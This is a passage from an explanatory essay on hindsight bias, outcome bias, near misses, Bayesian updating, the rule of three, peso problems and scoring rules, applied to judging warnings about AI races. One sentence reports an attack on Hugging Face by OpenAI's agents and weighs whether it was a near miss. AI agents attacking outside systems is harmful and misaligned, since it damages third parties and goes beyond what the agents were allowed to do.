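- *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment: "I said it would happen." After a quiet interval it becomes "I was never very worried."
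- *Inevitability* is a belief about the world: "It had to happen." The counterpart is "There was never going to be an accident."
- *Foreseeability* is a belief about one's own powers: "I knew it would happen." The counterpart is "I could tell at the time that the danger was exaggerated."

One component can occur without the others. A commentator may have an accurate copy of what she wrote in 2023 and still believe that nothing else could have happened since. Roese and Vohs cite experiments that separated the three components, but describe the evidence as sparse.

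How inevitable an outcome seems depends largely on how easily people can explain what caused it. A surprising outcome produces the strongest hindsight bias only if people find an explanation for it. A period without AI accidents is easy to explain by saying that firms took care because customers wanted reliable products and companies feared for their reputations. That explanation may be true, but the same facts were available to the people who gave the warning, and if there had been an accident, commentators would have explained it just as easily by the rush to release.

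Judgments of foreseeability depend more on people's motives. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled a situation that went badly tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. By that account, a company whose system had caused damage would tend to understate how foreseeable the damage was, and its critics would tend to overstate it.

### Judging a decision by its result

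Hindsight bias affects people's judgment of how likely an outcome seemed beforehand. Even when people know exactly how likely it was, the result can still affect their opinion of whoever made the decision.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to judge a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

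The risk was 8% either way, and the physician could not have known the result. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successful decisions higher.

The sample of twenty students was small, and each student judged both versions. This may have weakened the effect, because many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient made the decision, the difference was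 0.77.

Aiyer and colleagues tested only one scenario, and they warn against comparing the size of their effect directly with the original's because the designs differed. Neither experiment had a group that read no result, so we cannot tell from either whether a success improves people's opinion of a decision or a death damages it. This seriously limits what we can learn from them about the effect of a quiet interval on its own.

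Most people in the replication also thought the result *should* count. Only 44 said it definitely or probably should not, and even they rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. The majority seem to believe in judging by results, so pointing out the bias may not change their minds.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the situation of someone who urges caution. A man takes a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. If a developer delays a release for two months of testing while its rivals release at once and nothing goes wrong, people will see that it lost customers and that there was no accident to avoid. As with the gamble, they will think less of the delay, even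 if it was sensible given the risk at the time.

The same goes for a person who only gave a warning. A relative who advised the heart patient against surgery because of the 8% risk would have looked timid afterwards 92 times in 100. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of disaster should expect to look foolish nine times out of ten, even if the 10% is right.

After a disaster, outcome bias favours the person who warned of it. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) studied whom people blame for failing to prevent a terrorist attack. They found that blame depended on how severe and upsetting the attack was, largely regardless of how likely it had been. Someone who had warned of a frightening but very unlikely attack would therefore look wise if it happened, and officials who had spent money on more likely dangers would look negligent.

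### Separate errors

Baron and Hershey allowed that hindsight bias could cause outcome bias, since people who think the death was foreseeable may blame the physician for not foreseeing it, but they designed their experiments to find an effect that did not depend on this. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) measured both biases at once in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked 123 people in Britain and 159 in Germany to rate, on four-point scales, how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable that was, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London had been.

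People tended to rate the decision more highly if they thought the Games had succeeded, and also if they thought a good result had been foreseeable. In the British sample, among people who found the result equally foreseeable, each extra point for success went with a rating of the decision that was 0.60 of a point higher. Each extra point for foreseeability went with a rating 0.15 of a point higher. The German figures were 0.57 and 0.23. If success had mattered because it made the result look foreseeable, the analysis should have shown an indirect effect through foreseeability. That effect was only 0.04 in Britain and 0.03 in Germany, and neither figure was statistically significant.

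The study is correlational, and people who liked the idea of a London Olympics might have rated everything highly. It also measured how foreseeable the result seemed, but did not show that anyone had overestimated how foreseeable it was. Still, the study is a good reason to treat the errors separately. Someone may accept that nobody could have known in 2023 whether the next few years would be safe, and still think badly of those who called for a pause for proposing something so expensive.

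Blank and colleagues also point out that "decision" has two meanings. People can call ordering the fish a good decision because the fish was delicious, without implying that the diner reasoned well. Calling a warning "wrong" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the harm didn't come, or that the forecaster should have known it wouldn't.

### Lucky escapes

A period without a disaster may still include narrow escapes, and people often count these as evidence of safety.

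Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin defined a near miss as an event with "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" that by chance did not. In their abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, they report that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. But a narrow escape need not make people complacent. The interpretation matters, and near misses can "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions, as they write in their title.

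In an earlier paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager about the same ratings after a near miss as after a success, even though only luck had kept the near miss from becoming a failure.

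Dillon and Tinsley then had people run a simulated rover from day to day, with estimates of possible wheel damage. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses lower the risk people feel, which they distinguish from the risk calculated from the statistics.

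The drivers may have been right to relax a little if the published failure rate was uncertain, because a rover that survives several dangerous drives may well be tougher than its designers thought. That would not justify rating the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, because a near miss is evidence that something went wrong.

The impression of a narrow escape also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, which combines a field study with two laboratory experiments on attacks that nearly succeeded, found that as time passed, people thought similar attacks were less likely and that the failed attack had come less close to succeeding. How close the attack really came doesn't change over time, so it can't explain at least the second change.

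The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did little damage, and it could have been a near miss or simply a small accident. If the agents had a real chance of doing grave harm and by luck did not, the small damage is poor evidence of safety. If they were not capable of much worse, it would be wrong to treat the breach as a catastrophe that almost happened. Deciding which is true requires estimating what the agents could have done, given their abilities and access, because the damage would be small in either case.

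### Outcomes are evidence too

Outcomes do carry information, however, and a person who learned nothing from three years without a disaster would also be making a mistake. Roese and Vohs report that experienced decision-makers often resist the idea of hindsight bias for this reason.

The researchers agree that outcomes are informative. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn containing red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and two blue. The chance that the next ball will be blue is then 50%. If the next ball is blue, drawing blue should seem more likely than it did before.

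How much more likely depends on what the person believed about the urn at the start. If every mixture was equally probable, the chance of blue on the following draw is

(blue balls drawn + 1) ÷ (all balls drawn + 2),

which was 3/6, or 50%, before the fifth draw and is 4/7, or 57%, after it. A person who raises their estimate to 57% has learned from experience. A person who raises it to 70% has gone 13 points too far, and only those 13 points are bias. If the person had counted the balls beforehand and found equal numbers of each colour, the fifth draw would justify no change at all.

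Fischhoff admitted that his first experiment could not show how much of the change in estimates was justified, because nobody knows the correct probability of a Gurkha victory. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which knowing the outcome gave no good reason to answer differently. When students tried to reproduce the estimates of people who had not read a result, their answers could be compared with those people's actual estimates. When students tried to recall their forecasts for Nixon's trips, the right answers were on their original questionnaires. Baron and Hershey stated the risk of death in the heart case, so one patient's survival provided no further information about that risk.

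AI is closer to the urn with an unknown mixture. Nobody knows the hazard, so a quiet interval should lower people's estimates of it by an amount that depends on the interval's length, the exposure and what they believed before. Lowering an estimate in this way is not a bias. But Roese and Vohs distinguish using an outcome to decide what to do now, which is sensible, from using it to judge people who did not have it. Three quiet years can justify lowering an estimate of the danger today, but the claim that it was unreasonable to put the danger at 10% in 2023 needs an argument from what people knew then.

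The same question applies to Amodei's remark that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Even if he is right about the models of that time, whether the people who signed the pause letter judged badly depends on how much anyone could have known in March 2023 about the limits of those models and the ones about to follow.

An outcome can also be evidence about the forecaster. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. So a failed forecast counts more against someone who never explained their reasoning, because readers have little else to judge. If the forecaster published their reasons and probability, readers can examine those directly, and a single outcome adds less. A long series of outcomes is stronger evidence, since luck should even out and a forecaster can't reasonably blame it for every miss.

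### What helps

Asking people to be objective does very little to reduce the bias. Fischhoff's students still overestimated by about nine points when he told them to ignore the result. The CIA chapter describes a group that couldn't compensate for the bias even after researchers explained it, shared the results of earlier experiments, and asked them to correct for it.

A larger attempt to undo hindsight bias also failed. In November 2001, researchers asked a representative sample of 973 Americans for the probability of several terror-related events in the next 12 months (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*). A follow-up in late 2002 found hindsight bias in people's memories of their earlier judgments, and an intensive procedure meant to restore their original point of view did not work (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues,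 2005, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*). Reliving the emotions of the time did not work either, according to Medical News Today (2005), which quotes Fischhoff's advice to consult historical records instead of relying on memory.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs cite a 1991 analysis of earlier studies in which experts showed less of the bias, and a larger analysis from 2004 that found no relation between the bias and expertise.

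The usual advice is to write forecasts down beforehand, as the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* recommends, but this works only if people go back and read them. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts to say what they would have predicted for Nixon's trips. For events that had happened, about two thirds of them tended to give numbers that were too high, compared with about three quarters of those who had made forecasts. So making a forecast does little to help people remember it accurately. Looking it up avoids the problem because they no longer have to rely on memory.

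The forecast also has to be precise enough to check. The CIA chapter's author tried to repeat the memory experiment with intelligence analysts, which required forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. The agency's estimates seldom had both. The author found a few analysts who had made such forecasts, but the results were not clear-cut. Many warnings about AI have the same defect. The pause letter is still available, but it gives no probability, so readers cannot use it to establish how likely its signatories thought a disaster was. Even a perfect record corrects only distorted memory. A reader can correctly remember a forecast of 20% and still feel that the outcome was bound to happen.

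The most effective way to reduce that feeling is to explain how things could have gone otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and then learned which one was correct. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. They showed less hindsight bias than the others, though it did not disappear. Studies of auditors, legal judgments and political analysis have found similar benefits.

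In other experiments, people who had to think of ten ways events could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three.

Applied to AI, someone who thinks a quiet period has refuted the fear would describe two plausible ways a serious accident could have happened during it. Someone who thinks an incident has vindicated the fear would describe two ways the same developer, under the same pressure, could have avoided it. The CIA chapter proposes a quicker version, asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. The chapter says this may help but offers no experiment showing that it does.

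There is less evidence on how to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Sezer and colleagues, who found that the bias shrank when people had to consider the decision-maker's intentions before judging the decision. For a warning about AI, the nearest equivalent is to judge the forecaster's reasons before considering the outcome.

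## How much should a few years without disaster change the estimate?

Three years without a disaster should lower most people's estimate of the danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows by how much. If the chance of a disaster is h every year, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − h)^T.

Suppose, for illustration, that a worried view of AI implies a 10% chance of disaster each year and a calm view implies 1%. The chance of three years without disaster is then 0.9^3, or 0.729, if the worried view is right, and 0.99^3, or 0.970, if the calm view is right. Dividing 0.729 by 0.970 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.75. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

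Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. Someone who began with 50% confidence in each view had odds of 1 to 1 on the worried view. After three quiet years the odds are 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, about 43%. Someone who began at 90% should now be at 87%, and someone who began at 10% should be at 8%. The first person's confidence would take about 23 quiet years to fall from 50% to 10%.

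A disaster would have changed the estimate much more than a quiet year does. It is ten times as likely in any year on the worried view as on the calm view, so one disaster would raise confidence in the worried view from 50% to 91%, while one quiet year lowers it only to 48%. But this applies only to disasters that the two views strongly disagree about. If the event is a small accident, which is 80% likely on the worried view and 60% likely on the calm view, the likelihood ratio is 1.33 and confidence in the worried view rises only from 50% to 57%. Treating a minor incident as proof of the fear reads too much into weak evidence, as does treating three quiet years as a refutation.

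### If the danger grows with capability

A constant hazard poorly describes what most people fear, since they expect more capable systems to be more dangerous. Suppose that on the worried view the hazard was 0.5% in the first year, 1.5% in the second and 4.5% in the third. The chance of three quiet years is then 0.995 × 0.985 × 0.955, or 0.936. That is so close to the calm view's 0.970 that confidence in the worried view falls only from 50% to 49%. The first quiet year slightly favours the worried view, because 0.5% is lower than the calm view's 1%.

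Later years would be much more informative. If the hazard kept tripling, it would be 13.5% in the fourth year and 40.5% in the fifth. Confidence in the worried view would fall to 46% after a fourth quiet year and to 34% after a fifth. But the person has to commit to those figures beforehand, or they could postpone the predicted danger each time a year passed quietly.

### Evidence short of a disaster

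A leading indicator can change the estimate more in a few months than many years without disaster. Suppose the chance that developers would cut their testing time by some stated amount once rivals caught up was 90% on the worried view and 30% on the calm view. Rivals catch up, and testing time doesn't change. This result had a 10% chance on the worried view and a 70% chance on the calm view, so the likelihood ratio is 1/7 and confidence in the worried view falls from 50% to 12.5%. It would take about 20 years without disaster to have the same effect, assuming a constant annual chance of disaster of 10% on the worried view and 1% on the calm view. If developers had cut their testing by the stated amount, confidence in the worried view would have risen to 75%.

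Three quiet years at those constant hazards would take the 12.5% down only a little further, to about 10%. (Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that, on each view, the chance of a disaster in those years was the same whether or not testing time fell.)

The indicator is informative because the two views differ sharply on how likely it is, whereas three quiet years were likely under both. People who want to resolve the argument should therefore look for events that they would bet on differently and can check soon. How much a result should change someone's estimate also depends on why they were worried. Someone who puts the hazard at 10% because the technology is hard to control, regardless of competition, never expected rivals to change the amount of testing, so they have no reason to lower that figure when testing stays the same.

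### The rule of three

We can also interpret a clean record without choosing two views to compare. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, describes the *rule of three*. If none of n patients suffered a complication, we can be 95% confident that the chance of it is at most 3/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons. If the risk to each patient is r, the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − r)^n. The largest risk that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance is therefore

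r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

and when n is above 30, this is very close to 3/n. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation on the strength of a single series like these.

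A few years of AI development make a far smaller sample than that, and the shortcut fails. For four quiet years, 3/n is 75%, but the exact formula gives 53%. For three years, the shortcut gives 100% and the exact formula gives 63%. So at 95% confidence, four quiet years exclude only annual hazards above about 53%. Excluding a 10% hazard would take 29 quiet years, and excluding a 1% hazard would take about 300. Someone willing to accept less confidence can replace the 0.05 with a larger number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small medical trials. At 80% confidence, four quiet years exclude hazards above 33%.

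The 53% limit means only that if the hazard were that high, four years without disaster would have had a 5% chance of happening. It is easy to misread as an estimate of the danger. The same confusion can arise with medicines. Regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

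An actual estimate has to include what was known beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, returned to one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But suppose a doctor had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure beforehand that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that doctor should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

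The estimate still depends on prior beliefs when the starting point is meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues showed that statisticians' usual neutral starting points give very different answers when the event has not yet happened. The problem is severe with only three quiet years. If every annual hazard from 0 to 100% was equally probable at the start, the urn formula puts the chance of disaster in the fourth year at 1/5, or 20%. Another common choice, which gives more weight to hazards near 0 and 100%, puts it at 12.5%. Both starting points assume a 50% chance that the annual hazard is above 50%, which few people would accept for AI or for a contrast agent. Three years of data cannot overcome a poor starting assumption, so people who disagree about AI after a short quiet period do so mostly because their earlier beliefs differed.

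Using the highest plausible figure isn't always the cautious choice either. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the rate of false alarms. The chance that Casey had the disorder was 1.8% using that limit, but Winkler and colleagues calculated 5.3% using the best estimate, 1 in 14,000. Overstating the rate of false alarms therefore made the disorder look less likely. They concluded that it is better to be candid about everything one knows than to build caution into each number.

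### What to count

So far the unit of exposure has been the year, which works only if every year offers the same opportunity for harm. The security researcher Geer (2015) discussed a similar problem with cybercrime. Security firms counted attacks per year and reported that the internet was becoming more dangerous. The researcher Eric Jardine divided the number of attacks by the growing size of the internet and found it much safer than people thought. Geer agreed that anyone counting harm should also ask "how much opportunity for mayhem there is", but doubted whether anyone could measure that opportunity in such a complex system.

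For AI there are at least three candidates, and the best choice depends on how the harm would occur:

- *Years* suit a danger that is always present and changes slowly, such as a standing temptation to cut corners.
- *Model releases* suit a danger that comes from launching something whose abilities nobody fully understands.
- *Hours of use by systems able to do harm* suit accidents and misuse during operation. An hour in which a simple chatbot corrects spelling would not count.

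Years without disaster test the fear about racing only if developers had close rivals during that time. A thousand hours of safe use at a developer with no competitors is evidence about the technology, but it can't show whether competition makes developers careless.

Counting hours instead of years doesn't add evidence. Suppose that capable systems ran for a million hours in each of three quiet years. The rule of three then limits the risk to 3 in 3 million, or one disaster per million hours, which sounds low. But if the systems run for another million hours next year, the chance of at least one disaster at that rate is 63%, the same limit that the exact formula gave for three quiet years.

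When use is growing, it matters whether exposure is measured in years or in hours of use. If use had been 1 million hours in the first year, 10 million in the second and 100 million in the third, the third year would contain 90% of the exposure. If growth continued at that rate, the fourth year would contain 1,000 million hours, nine times as many as the first three combined. A record of 111 million hours without a disaster is compatible with a rate of 3 disasters per 111 million hours, which would mean about 27 disasters in the fourth year. Even if use only doubles every year, each year contains more exposure than all the earlier ones combined.

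These calculations also assume that each hour is an independent trial. If a model's dangerous fault appears only in a situation that hasn't yet occurred, a million hours with that model may be closer to one trial than to a million. When a new model replaces it, some of the old record no longer applies.

Geer went further and argued that a day without a disaster does not make one less likely. Critics used to tell people like Geer that if a huge cyberattack were so likely, "it would have happened by now". Geer replied with the example of 18 September 2001, when a virus called Nimda began spreading faster than any before it and left a hidden way into the computers it infected. An older virus could make a computer's modem dial the American emergency number repeatedly, and the line stayed open until the operator hung up. Geer argued that if anyone had thought to send the old virus through the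 new opening, emergency lines across the United States could have failed overnight, and that only luck prevented it.

The near miss is a good reason to raise an estimate of the hazard, but the conclusion goes too far. Nobody knew the hazard exactly, so each quiet day should still have lowered the estimate slightly, as with the urn of unknown mixture. A reasonable person in 2001 would have combined many weak signs of safety with one strong sign of danger, the near miss.

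### The peso problem

Economists often have to account for a feared event that does not appear in their data. In the 1970s Mexico fixed the peso to the US dollar, but Mexican interest rates stayed higher than American ones. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, reports that the economist Milton Friedman thought markets expected a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

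Suppose investors had put the chance of such a fall at 5% a year. Their expected loss would have been 2.3% a year, so they would have wanted about that much extra interest to hold pesos. For as long as the exchange rate held, they would have seemed, judging by the record alone, to overestimate the danger year after year. Reasonable forecasts of a rare event can look consistently mistaken over a short period, which is known as the *peso problem*.

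Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, found a case that lasted three years. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stopped targeting interest rates and let them fluctuate widely. Investors seemed to believe that political pressure would force a reversal. While they waited, people who held three-month deposits tended to earn less than people who kept renewing one-month deposits, as would happen if investors expected a fall in rates that didn't come. The Federal Reserve did change its policy in late 1982. In Lewis's tests, the data were consistent with a model in which investors had given the change a plausible probability all along. This result supports the investors' judgment better than the reversal itself does, because the reversal could have happened even if their probabilities were badly wrong.

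The peso problem could excuse any failed forecast if it couldn't be tested, but Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001) tested it in *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*. American interest rates did not fit a standard theory in which long-term rates reflect the short-term rates that investors expect. One possible explanation was that investors had reasonably feared very high rates that never came. In the American data, the short-term rate never went above 16.3%, but Italy, Japan and Australia had all had rates above 19%. The researchers therefore pooled data from seven countries, on the strong assumption that what happened in one could have happened in any of the others. This considerably weakened the evidence against the theory, but they still had to reject it, because the absence of very high rates from the American data could not fully explain the mismatch.

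An equivalent study of AI would be based on other industries in which firms raced to market with dangerous products. It would need an even stronger assumption, since drugs and aircraft may be poor guides to general-purpose AI.

The price of insurance can also reveal a danger that hasn't appeared in the record. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, studied investors who borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in those with high ones. This had been very profitable on average, and the usual measures of risk could not explain why. Burnside and colleagues calculated what investors would have earned if they had also bought options, contracts that protected them against large currency movements. The risk-adjusted profit was no longer statistically different from zero. They concluded that the uninsured investors had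 been rewarded for accepting a danger that did not occur during the period.

They acknowledged the objection that some set of assumptions about an unseen event will always fit. They therefore made a second estimate of how much investors would value money during the feared event, this time from insurance against stock market falls, and it agreed with the first. Premiums for insurance against AI accidents might provide similar evidence, but not about human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect a payout.

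### Disasters that leave no observers

Our survival may not show that extinction-level disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to look back on one. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that this makes us underestimate the risk, since a huge catastrophe could still happen but we can't find traces of a past one that would have prevented our existence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes a similar point about events that could destroy whole planets. Our existence does not seem to rule out that a typical region of space suffers one every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky. The paper tries to get around this problem by using our position in time as evidence, and arrives at an upper limit of about one such event per billion years.

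Later writers called the range of histories that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) uses a simple model of supervolcanoes to argue that the shadow does not bias estimates. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of an eruption before each generation, and that life has a 50% chance of surviving each eruption. Each generation then has a 90% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 5% chance of extinction. Survivors looking back will typically find eruptions before 5 in every 95 generations, or 5.3%, although the true rate is 10%. The historical record therefore seems to make the world look safer than it is.

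The objection is that such reasoning neglects a base rate. Suppose this dangerous world is compared with a safe one, in which eruptions really do have a 5.3% chance and life always survives them. Survivors in both worlds would find the same kind of record. But life has only about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 generations in the dangerous world, and is certain to last in the safe one. So people who know that life has lasted that long should treat their survival as strong evidence that they live in the safe world. Similarly, someone who eats a wild mushroom and is alive a week later has good reason to think it wasn't deadly, even though they could never have observed that it had killed them.

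The mushroom example makes Thomas's conclusion more convincing, though philosophers still dispute how to treat evidence that we could not have failed to observe. The answer makes little difference over a short quiet interval. If the disaster is extinction, three quiet years lower confidence in the worried view from 50% to 43% if survival counts as evidence, and leave it at 50% if it doesn't. This dispute doesn't apply to an accident that kills thousands of people, because billions would be left to notice it.

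### When silence is strong evidence

In ordinary cases, the greater problem is that people may be present and still not hear about the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where residents are asked about burglaries and none are reported. If 99% of residents answered, burglary must at least be rare, but if only 10% answered, it could be common among the rest.

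If the hazard is h and the public would learn of the harm with probability d, the chance of hearing of no harm in a given year is 1 − h × d. For a catastrophe, d is close to 1 because it would be almost impossible to hide, but d could be far lower for a serious accident inside a company with no duty to report it.

The table shows how far confidence in a worried view should fall from 50% if nobody hears of any harm. Under the calm view, the chance of harm is 1% a year throughout.

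| Annual hazard on the worried view | Quiet years | Chance that the public would learn of the harm | Confidence in the worried view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 100% | 43% |
| 10% | 3 | 30% | 48% |
| 10% | 30 | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 3 | 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% | 38% |

A period without disaster is strong evidence against a forecast when the forecast risk was high, the period was long and the harm would have been hard to miss. Three years without a catastrophe could largely refute a 2023 forecast that each year would probably bring one. They would barely weaken a forecast that put the chance at 10% a year or expected the danger to arrive with later systems, so it is a mistake to reject all these forecasts together.

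## How can a warning be scored if its condition was unmet, its time has not come, or people acted on it?

A warning about an AI race can be harder to score than a weather forecast, which forecasters can check within a day. The developers may never get close enough to each other to race, the period the warning covers may have years to run, or companies and governments may act on the warning and change what happens. Statisticians have methods for handling each of these problems, all based on a rule for grading ordinary forecasts.

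### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a grading scheme that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. Under many earlier schemes, forecasters could do better by "playing the system", as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, put it. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is now usually written as

(f − y)²,

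where f is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier also counted the error in the forecast of no rain, which doubles every score.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces f. The score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

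The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is zero only if f equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. A *proper scoring rule* is any way of grading probability forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true belief.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and y instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%, so they would have an incentive to deny a risk they believed in.

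A score means little without another to compare it with. Brier described ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten days, so a forecaster who had said 30% every day would have scored 0.42. The ten forecasts scored better because they distinguished wet days from dry ones.

### If the condition was unmet

Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets people make a pair of forecasts, one for each way a condition could turn out. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Users gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if the rival search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing doesn't reach 5%, Metaculus scores the 44% forecast and voids the other.

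Voiding is fair, since nobody can tell whether 56% was right. But it can discard the forecasts people disagree about. Suppose Ann gives a 40% chance of a serious AI accident within three years if developers race closely, and 5% if they don't, while Ben gives 5% in both cases. If there is no close race, their forecasts for a close race are voided and both are scored only on their 5% for the other case. They get the same score, even though they disagreed about the effect of racing.

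If a warning's condition is unmet, part of the forecast can still be scored if the forecaster also gave a probability for the condition. If Ann had put the chance of a close race at 90%, that forecast would score 0.81, which is very poor. She would have been wrong about whether developers would race, but her view of what racing does would still be untested.

Climate scientists found a better solution than voiding. A projection of global warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. Climate models are meant to predict the response, not the economic growth or government policy that affects emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, therefore judged old models on the warming they implied for the emissions that actually occurred.

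At face value, 10 of 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001 were consistent with the warming that followed, measured in most cases up to 2017. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then allowed for differences in *forcing*, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real climate, they calculated

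3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is roughly the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of forcing. That is 2.2°C per doubling. If forcing in fact rose by 1.0 and temperature by 0.6°C, the real climate also warmed by 2.2°C per doubling. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model had the climate's response exactly right.

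By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened. The best-known is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. Its "most plausible" scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics held this against it. But the scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives a response to forcing about a fifth too strong, and Hausfather and colleagues found the model's response consistent with observations once they allowed for uncertainty.

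This adjustment could excuse a failure, but it could also turn an apparent success into one. A 1970 projection had matched the observed temperatures, but it failed once the researchers allowed for forcing. It had probably matched because its model responded too strongly but left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Over all 17 projections, the average skill score was 0.69 with or without the adjustment, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change.

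The method works less well when real conditions differ greatly from the assumed ones. Another of Hansen's scenarios assumed such drastic cuts in emissions that forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. The model passed under his other two scenarios but failed under this one, and Hausfather and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of their method.

To judge a warning about racing in this way, we would need to measure the condition, and the forecaster would need to have said beforehand how the effect depends on it. Otherwise, adjusting for the condition could make almost any warning look correct. Suppose a forecaster expected the leading developer's lead to shrink by ten months and predicted that testing time would fall by 5 percentage points for each month lost, or 50 points in total. If the lead shrank by only four months and testing time fell by 20 points, the forecaster overestimated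 how much rivals would catch up but correctly predicted the incentive's effect on testing. Most of the game-theory models predict only whether testing rises or falls, so they would allow a much weaker check.

### The branch that nobody sees

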